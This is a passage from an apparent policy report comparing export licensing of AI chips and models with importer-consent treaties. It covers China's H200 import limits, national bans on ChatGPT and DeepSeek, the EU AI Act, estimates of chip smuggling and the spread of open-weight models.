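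The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* called the instruction deliberately vague and gave university research labs as an example of buyers that might still get approval. The vagueness let officials relax the policy later without repealing anything, and it left buyers with no published rule to challenge.

Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026) reported on 5 March that Nvidia had stopped producing chips for China. Twelve days later, Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026) reported that the company was starting again because many customers had placed orders. The US government had approved small amounts by then, but Nvidia did not know whether China would let any in.

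China relented slightly in the summer. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" for its AI companies while still aiming for technological self-sufficiency. In mid-July the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

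By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that China approved each delivery individually, in a process much like the American review. In its forecast that month, Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

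In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) carried a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If all ten buyers approved by Washington had received that many, the total would be about 100,000, a sixth of the number waiting in Hong Kong.

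On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October. She said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, so it is unclear whether Beijing caused the halt.

The sales figure and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sales to China in that quarter, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high.

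### Two approvals that nobody coordinated

An H200 therefore needed both governments' permission to reach a data centre in Shanghai, although no treaty required it. Suppose Tencent orders 100,000 and the Bureau of Industry and Security licenses all of them, subject to its tests and conditions. The chips travel through the United States to Hong Kong. If China then lets 10,000 into the mainland, the other 90,000 have to wait.

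Hong Kong suited both governments' rules unusually well because it lies outside the mainland's customs border, but US export law treats it as part of China. A licence for a Chinese buyer can therefore cover it. Once the chips were installed in Hong Kong, engineers in Shenzhen could use them over a network, so China's refusal was more effective against imports of hardware than against access to computing power.

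As the stockpile also shows, a formal system of double approval would add a duty to get the importer's consent before export. Britain, for example, cannot export morphine to Malaysia until Malaysia has agreed to receive it. No such rule required the United States to ask whether China would accept the chips, or China to answer.

In another respect, China's domestic power to refuse imports is wider than a treaty right would be. The Rotterdam Convention's rules keep a country from refusing imports to protect its own producers, but China limited imports of American chips to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. World trade law limits import bans, but it has a national security exception, and other governments would struggle to challenge an instruction that officials gave in private meetings.

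China could refuse imported AI chips and use its own, though they are less powerful. Malaysia would have the same legal power to turn away a shipment, but it has no domestic substitute and would risk losing the data-centre investment it has worked to attract.

### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Governments have mostly used privacy and security law against chatbots. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It found no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train ChatGPT, and objected that OpenAI neither informed people properly nor checked users' ages. OpenAI, rather than the Garante, then blocked Italian users from the website. It restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

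OpenAI obeyed the ban within a day or so, but many users found ways around it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of software developers in Italy with that of developers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose. The ban therefore did more to change OpenAI's behaviour than to keep Italians away from ChatGPT.

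DeepSeek's chatbot, which became popular worldwide in January 2025, met several kinds of restriction within weeks.

| | Legal ground | What the government restricted | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | EU data protection law | Processing of Italian users' data | From 30 January 2025, with no known end |
| South Korea | Personal information law | New downloads of the app | 15 February to 28 April 2025 |
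| Taiwan | Information-security rules for public bodies | Use by government agencies, state schools, state-owned companies and critical infrastructure | From early 2025, with no known end |
| Australia | A direction under the government's protective security policy | DeepSeek products on federal government systems and devices | From 4 February 2025, with no known end |

Italy got the least cooperation from the companies behind DeepSeek, which told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but according to early press reports the website was still reachable from Italy. OpenAI had wanted to keep doing business in Europe, whereas DeepSeek apparently had little there for the Garante to threaten.

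South Korea made a more limited request of DeepSeek and got more from it. The company agreed to suspend downloads, but people who already had the app could keep using it. The privacy regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text of their requests, to companies abroad without proper consent. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned after about ten weeks.

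The Taiwanese and Australian bans are easier to enforce because each government manages its own computers, but private citizens can still use DeepSeek at home.

None of these measures covered DeepSeek's open weights. An Italian company could download the model and run it on servers in Milan. No personal data would then go to China, so the privacy objection would mostly disappear. If a government was worried about the model itself, for example because it would help with a cyberattack, it would need a different law and a way to find the copies.

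In January 2026 Malaysia's communications regulator also restricted access to a chatbot, xAI's Grok, after people used it to create sexual images of real women and children. Indonesia had done the same a day earlier. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after less than two weeks, when the regulator was satisfied with xAI's new safeguards. So a middle-sized country can get an AI company to add safeguards, although British and European regulators were investigating Grok at the same time, and their pressure may have mattered more.

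### China's approval before launch

The Italian and Malaysian regulators acted after the public had begun using the services. China's 2023 rules on generative AI instead require a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the public. Hogue-Spears reports in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that 346 services had filed by April 2025.

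China's rules cover services offered to the Chinese public and exclude research and internal company tools. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the regulator can ask other bodies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. China already had a national system for filtering foreign websites, so it could enforce such a block better than most countries.

Review can be quick for a company that prepares. Baidu released its chatbot to the public on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the rules took effect. Foreign companies have a harder time. In November 2024 a senior Chinese official told the Financial Times that Apple would face a long and difficult process to bring its own AI to Chinese phones without a local partner.

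The assessment covers political content as well as safety, so the state can refuse a model to protect itself from criticism, which does little for the people whose consent it claims to give. Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing could extend the same process to dangerous capabilities, for example by requiring developers to disclose how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

### The EU AI Act as a condition of entry

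The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed market-access rule for AI. It puts the burden of proof on sellers, wherever they are based.

Suppose a Brazilian company makes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in Belgium. The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company must assess and reduce the risks, document how the system works, show that it meets the Act's standards and register it in an EU database. The company must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who keeps the documents for regulators and must drop the company as a client if the company breaks its duties.

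If a Belgian distributor brings the software to market under the Brazilian company's name, it counts as an importer. It must check that the company has completed these steps, and may not sell the software if it has reason to think the company hasn't. This gives regulators someone within their jurisdiction to punish. If the Brazilian company sells directly over the internet, there may be no importer, and the representative becomes the main point of contact.

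Most of this does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there before offering such a model in the EU, unless the model is open-source and does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls.

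A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation and, if other measures fail, restrict the model or order it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

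These duties give the Commission some of what importer consent would provide, including information from the developer and sometimes early warning. But a developer that meets them can bring a model into the EU without waiting for the Commission to approve it.

### What a treaty would add

A state can refuse an AI product under domestic law, but that law usually doesn't provide the information it needs to decide. Italy acted against ChatGPT four months after its release, and days after a fault exposed some users' data. Under a procedure like the Cartagena Protocol's, OpenAI or the US government would have had to describe the product to Italian officials before it first became available in Italy. Malaysia could pass a law requiring the same of foreign developers, but it would have to find those that didn't comply.

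Without a treaty, the supplier state also has no duty to help enforce a refusal. India would have such a duty if Malaysia refused a pesticide under the Rotterdam Convention. When governments restricted DeepSeek, China's foreign ministry accused them of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade, and China had no obligation to make the company block Italian users. A treaty duty to help would be most useful for services that run on the developer's machines, because the supplier state has power over those machines, while the recipient can only try to block the connection.

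States with large markets can make up for much of this by bargaining. Nvidia publicly answered China's questions about the H20 within a week because it hoped to keep selling there. Developers give information to the Commission because they want access to a market of about 450 million people. Italy benefited from the same market in 2023, since other European regulators could have followed its example.

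Even the EU can lose products because of its rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next Llama model that could handle images as well as text in the EU, because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. A country with a few million people offers developers a much smaller market. If it demanded test results in its own language and a local representative, a developer might find it cheaper to leave. The government would then no longer be worrying about an unexamined model, but it would be complaining that its country had been excluded.

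## Whether either kind of control holds in practice

Some analysts think that governments cannot control the spread of AI for long. Within three weeks of the June order against Anthropic, Alvin Graylin, a Stanford researcher, and Jon Rosenwasser, a former US intelligence official, made this case in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (2026). They wrote that a commercial model is "not enriched uranium that can be physically contained with no consequences". Hundreds of millions of people rely on such models, and people who fear losing access will look for alternatives, many of them Chinese models that anyone can download.

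The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing* (2026) compares AI with spyware. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but when one of them tightens its rules, "vendors simply relocate". The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. Buyers of AI can also use foreign subsidiaries. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export law did not forbid the sales, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military.

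Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The British think tank recommends combining limits on computing power with restrictions on how people use models and checks on who rents cloud computing. The Atlantic Council also wants better controls, such as rules that follow a company's owners and staff to any new firm they set up. Graylin and Rosenwasser would rather keep American models open to the world.

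These sources all concern exports, but importing states have the same difficulty. If Malaysia refused a foreign model, a Malaysian company could use it through a subsidiary in Singapore, and Malaysian customs officers would have nothing to inspect.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, about a third of the country's total AI computing power. One H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of a single H100 chip. The estimate's 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled.

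Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined them. It started with public allegations that chips had gone missing or left their legitimate supply chain, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

The allowance for undiscovered smuggling affects the estimate most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25%. Each known chip therefore represents four diverted chips at the middle value and ten at the low end. There is no direct evidence for this share, so Epoch AI drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

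The other method starts with dealers in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for each dealer's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then added chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the methods share some news reports and probably count some of the same chips.

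Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, also extrapolated from known cases and estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
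| Zakaria | Up to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Both later estimates borrow from the CNAS model, so the three are not independent. Much of the difference between those two comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI assumes more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each of which counts as more than one H100.

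The evidence behind the total for known cases is also weaker than it appears. Two cases, involving Supermicro servers and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, or 89%. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company, but in their indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth reached China. The Megaspeed figure is based on Bloomberg's report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's records showed about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

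Trade records give firmer evidence of much smaller amounts. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, roughly 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months to January 2026, often as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. These counts cover only chips named in the documents, so they are closer to a minimum than an estimate of the total.

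National trade statistics suggest a larger flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion difference, but two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as when only one of them counts goods that merely passed through a port. Under the drug treaties, an international board asks governments to explain such mismatches, but no organization does this for chips.

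### Prosecutions and failed inspections

The United States now prosecutes smugglers more actively. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) says prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations, over chips worth billions of dollars. In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026. They described a senior Nvidia manager as the "central figure" in a scheme to sell 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

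The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of how well the controls work, because it could rise if enforcement improved or if smuggling grew. The smuggling methods are more informative. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists companies that looked legitimate, transit points in South-East Asia and false labels. A licensing officer who reads only the application would take such a company for an ordinary buyer.

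Inspections can fail too. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor in the Supermicro case, pleaded guilty in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for an inspection in December 2025, then made false statements to the US official who had come to check on the real servers, which were already in China. Supermicro is not a defendant, and the charges against its co-founder and a former sales manager remain allegations.

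Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Prosecutors can then punish the smugglers, but the chips usually stay in China, where selling them is legal. In the morphine trade, by contrast, the exporting and importing governments both want to find a missing shipment.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing signs that chips might have been diverted. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

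Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in South-East Asia, according to C4ADS, which cites Bloomberg and The New York Times. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026.

Singapore's investigation has also been inconclusive. Police investigated Huang over suspected false declarations about server purchases but found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They warned her for giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. Inquiries into Megaspeed and six other people continue. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

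The US government still cited the risk of diversion when it imposed its November rule on Singapore and four other countries. Licensing lets officials act on suspicion in this way, because they can refuse future sales without proving a crime. But the Megaspeed case also shows that a supplier state may be slow to learn what has happened to chips in another country, even when that country's police help.

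### Computing power that stays abroad

None of the smuggling estimates counts chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, US rules generally allowed a Chinese customer to rent such chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes this rented capacity and puts the total available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from Chinese-made chips and remote access, with smaller shares from smuggled chips and legal imports.

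Some remote users do not need a fast network connection. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models home. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report. If the account is right, the chips stayed where the seller had sent them, and customs inspectors would have found nothing wrong.

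Chinese-owned companies can also buy chips inside the United States, where a sale is not an export. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), CBS News found that some of these companies then leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. On 12 November a group of senators had asked the Commerce Department to deal with this gap, along with smuggling and remote access.

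The November rule was meant to restrict rented computing, but it is too new for anyone to know whether it works. Data centres that already had Chinese customers covered by the rule have until February 2027 to obtain licences.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

By some measures, Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence found that they trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in reporting good news, but its figure also suggests that the gap is narrowing.

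Estimates of the gap in months look less favourable to China. The senators who wrote to the Commerce Department cited six to nine months, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also put the possible gap at up to nine months and listed export controls among the pressures on Chinese laboratories.

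Estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by 3% and by nine months can both be accurate. Suppose the best American model solves 97% of the problems in a test and the best Chinese model solves 94%. The difference is about 3%, but the problems that only the American model solves may be the hardest ones, and Chinese developers might need most of a year to build a model that can solve them. A new American release can also widen the gap immediately.

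The evidence on computing power is clearer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China makes itself. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

China cannot yet make up the difference at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Most of Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

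Export controls are an important reason for this. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, and they have trouble obtaining high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese-made memory. Huawei has done better than that so far, partly by stockpiling and smuggling foreign components. Its leading chip in 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

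Supporters of the controls regard this as success. The Council on Foreign Relations published similar projections, with Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and argued that the United States should keep the restrictions. Supporters believe Chinese models would be better and more widely used if their developers had more chips.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls left the United States worse off because they forced Chinese developers to build a domestic supply chain and cheaper models, many of which the developers then gave away. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* likewise credits the chip shortage with pushing Chinese laboratories towards efficient designs and open collaboration. Its example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost less than $300,000 to develop from an earlier model, V3. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training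 V3, so it doesn't show that a laboratory with few chips could have built R1 from scratch.

Chatham House takes a position between these two. It accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model at a much lower price.

Distillation makes the evidence harder to interpret. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee in June 2026 that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude models to train its own models. If Chinese developers learned a lot this way, a small performance gap between Chinese and American models may reflect access to American models more than the effect of the chip controls. Chinese laboratories might then fall behind again if American companies learned to prevent distillation.

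China has turned away most of the H200s that the US approved, so part of its chip shortage in 2026 was its own choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable models regardless of its other goals.

The controls have very probably reduced computing power in China, despite the smuggling. Their effect on the quality of the best Chinese models is much less certain, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. A chip shortage may matter more for serving millions of customers than for training one good model. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which fits that explanation, although lower prices could also account for the gap.

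### The turn to other suppliers after June 2026

Critics of the June order against Anthropic predicted that it would drive customers to other suppliers. Several suppliers tried to attract them. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

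Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to American policy, and Sakana's slogan plainly was one. But neither Z.ai nor Rio could have developed a model in a day or two, so the order can at most have affected when they released their models and how they presented them. The American defence contractor Palantir also urged customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate, which helps show that America's competitors were not the only ones worried.

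The main evidence of a change in use comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the traffic among its top models in 2026. They published these figures on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so most of the growth must have come before it. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think model also build on Qwen.

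OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. They have chosen a service that makes switching between models easy, and its figures exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Usage is also measured in tokens of text, so a cheap model that handles a million simple requests may have a large share of traffic but a small share of spending.

GLM-5.2 would probably have won customers even without the order, because it topped a worldwide ranking for agents that write software and was free to download. Measuring the order's effect would require monthly figures from before and after June, preferably comparing foreign customers, who had reason to fear another ban, with American ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no such comparison. The announcements show that suppliers saw an opportunity, but it is unknown how many customers moved because of the order.

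### What trade figures say about importer consent

Importer consent has a longer record, and economists have used trade statistics to study it. In *Waste of Effort?*, Derek Kellenberg and Arik Levinson (2014) compared yearly waste shipments between pairs of countries before and after one of the partners ratified the Basel Convention or its Ban Amendment. They found almost no evidence that shipments fell after ratification relative to what other influences would predict.

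Results for the Rotterdam Convention are more encouraging. In *Are International Environmental Policies Effective?* (2019), Tamara Núñez-Rocha and Inmaculada Martínez-Zarzoso studied it together with the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts certain long-lasting pollutants. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. They reported that ratification was associated with less trade in hazardous chemicals from the OECD's mostly rich members to countries outside it.

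Neither result directly shows whether consent works, because a consent treaty is meant to give the importer a choice, which need not reduce trade. Suppose Malaysia imports 100 tonnes of a pesticide a year. After reading the Rotterdam guidance, its officials decide that farmers need the product but must wear protective clothing. Imports stay at 100 tonnes and fewer farmers fall ill. A study of trade would find no effect, even though the treaty had worked as its drafters intended.

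Trade could also fall for other reasons. If a manufacturer stopped making the pesticide because a better one was available, imports would drop even in countries where officials had never read the guidance. Governments that ratify early may also be the ones most worried about chemicals, and might have restricted them anyway.

The waste figures also have problems. Customs categories do not fully separate hazardous waste from harmless scrap, so a fall in hazardous shipments might not show in the total. Exporters can avoid the Basel procedure by describing broken computers as second-hand goods, which would reduce the recorded trade in waste while the real trade continued. The Ban Amendment did not enter into force until December 2019, so Kellenberg and Levinson could test only whether countries that ratified it early had changed their behaviour before then.

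A better test would check whether shipments of a chemical continued after a government's refusal to import it took effect. Researchers could do this for some listed chemicals, because the Rotterdam secretariat publishes each country's import decisions and some of the chemicals have their own customs codes. Interviews with officials could show whether they had used the information to decide. Such a study would measure how well refusals hold, which is closer to what Epoch AI tries to measure for chips. The existing evidence on licensing mostly concerns violations, while the evidence on consent mostly concerns the volume of trade, so it cannot show which kind of control works better.

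### Published weights

Both export licensing and importer consent need a point at which someone can see a transfer and stop it. AI chips have one because they are physical goods from a few manufacturers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that governments can detect large training runs because the sites they need use a lot of electricity. But it notes that export controls do not themselves show who is using the chips after a sale, or whether the chips have moved to another country.

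Data-centre operators could provide some of that information. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The operator was cooperating in those tests, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise what they are doing.

Access to a model that runs on its developer's machines can also be controlled, because the developer can refuse any request. The developer may not know who is asking, as the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's complaint against Alibaba suggest, but it can close an account when it finds out.

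A supplier state can control the release of a model's weights only before the developer publishes them. China's draft rules would require a licence at that stage. After publication, the recipient state cannot hold the weights at the border while its officials decide whether to consent.

Keeping a model's weights private may not keep its capabilities from the people a government fears most. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models withholding as a race between attackers and defenders to find a substitute. Well-funded attackers might steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders such as small companies and volunteer programmers often have fewer options, so withholding a model may delay them more.

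In the model, the chance that a group has found a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which it finds one. Commey's example sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so after one year 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore have helped the other 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders.

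Publication may still be the worse choice, because the rates are assumptions and an attacker may do more damage with a model than a defender can prevent. Commey also considers opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a similar model, so they would gain nearly the full benefit from its release. He compares four policies, from keeping the model on the developer's machines to publishing it with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

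Someone who downloads the open model Kimi K3 still needs dozens of AI chips to run it as its developer recommends, so chip controls can limit who runs the largest open models and how many people they serve. Chip controls do much less to limit the use of smaller models, some of which run on an ordinary laptop that no government licenses.

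## Why AI governance took the exporter-controlled form

Governments could have negotiated a treaty that let each recipient state decide which AI chips or models to accept, as the Rotterdam Convention does for pesticides. There are six plausible explanations for why they used export licences instead, and each can be tested against the record.

One explanation for exporter control is that only a few countries can make the best chips and models. If so, we would expect governments to license products that only a few countries can make, and those licences to become less effective as production spreads.

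Another explanation is that officials came to see AI as a military and strategic asset. If so, we would expect them to restrict exports to rivals, exempt allies, and care more about their own country's lead than about accidents in the importing country.

Convenience may also have mattered. US officials already had an export-control law that they could use without asking any other government. If convenience did matter, we would expect officials to act quickly, but also to adopt controls that follow the limits of that law even when the danger lies outside them.

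Importing countries may not have wanted a right to refuse AI, because most of them ask for more of it. If so, only governments that see harm at home would demand consent. There is also no agreed list of hazardous AI to which consent could apply. If that is the obstacle, consent requirements would appear first for narrow products that several countries have already banned.

Finally, world trade law has an exception for security measures. If this exception shaped the form AI governance took, we would expect governments to describe their controls as security measures, even when the controls also help their own industries, and challenges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) to fail or stall.

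### How officials came to treat chips as a strategic asset

In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, published *Blueprint for Action*. The report argued that export controls on AI algorithms would probably not work because the algorithms were already widely available. It recommended controlling hardware that only the United States and a few close allies could make.

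The commission mainly targeted the equipment for making advanced chips, especially the machines that print circuits onto silicon. China accounted for 29% of world imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, but none of the largest or most sophisticated manufacturers were Chinese. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for sales of the best machines to China, to help keep China two generations behind. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors* reported that regulators had long aimed for such a gap in practice. The commission's case for export controls therefore relied on both the concentration of supply and strategic rivalry with China.

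For AI chips themselves, the commission proposed milder requirements. An American company selling high-end chips to China would have to certify that the buyer would not use them for abuses such as mass surveillance, and keep records of its sales. The commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could substantially damage the American industry.

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rules, President Biden's National Security Adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also cited the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its military to use chips from dishwashers. He concluded that export controls could be used to hurt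 an adversary as well as to prevent harm.

CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) says that the United States had previously refused to sell China technology that was likely to have a military use, or whose loss would weaken the American advantage in advanced commercial technology with possible military uses. The new aim justified restricting chip sales even to harmless buyers, because any buyer's progress could narrow the American lead. *Seismic Shift*, from the think tank CSIS, called the October rules the most expansive export-control action in decades.

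Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the export controls to officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They included Jason Matheny, who had worked at NSCAI, and Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. CSET had already worked out options for such controls. Its *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* compared restricting only the machines that print circuits with restricting other kinds of chipmaking equipment.

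According to Transformer, the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would gain irreversible dominance. Transformer discloses that its main funder also funded CSET. Its account appears to contain at least one error. It says the 2022 rules restricted model weights, but Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the January 2025 weight controls as the first of their kind.

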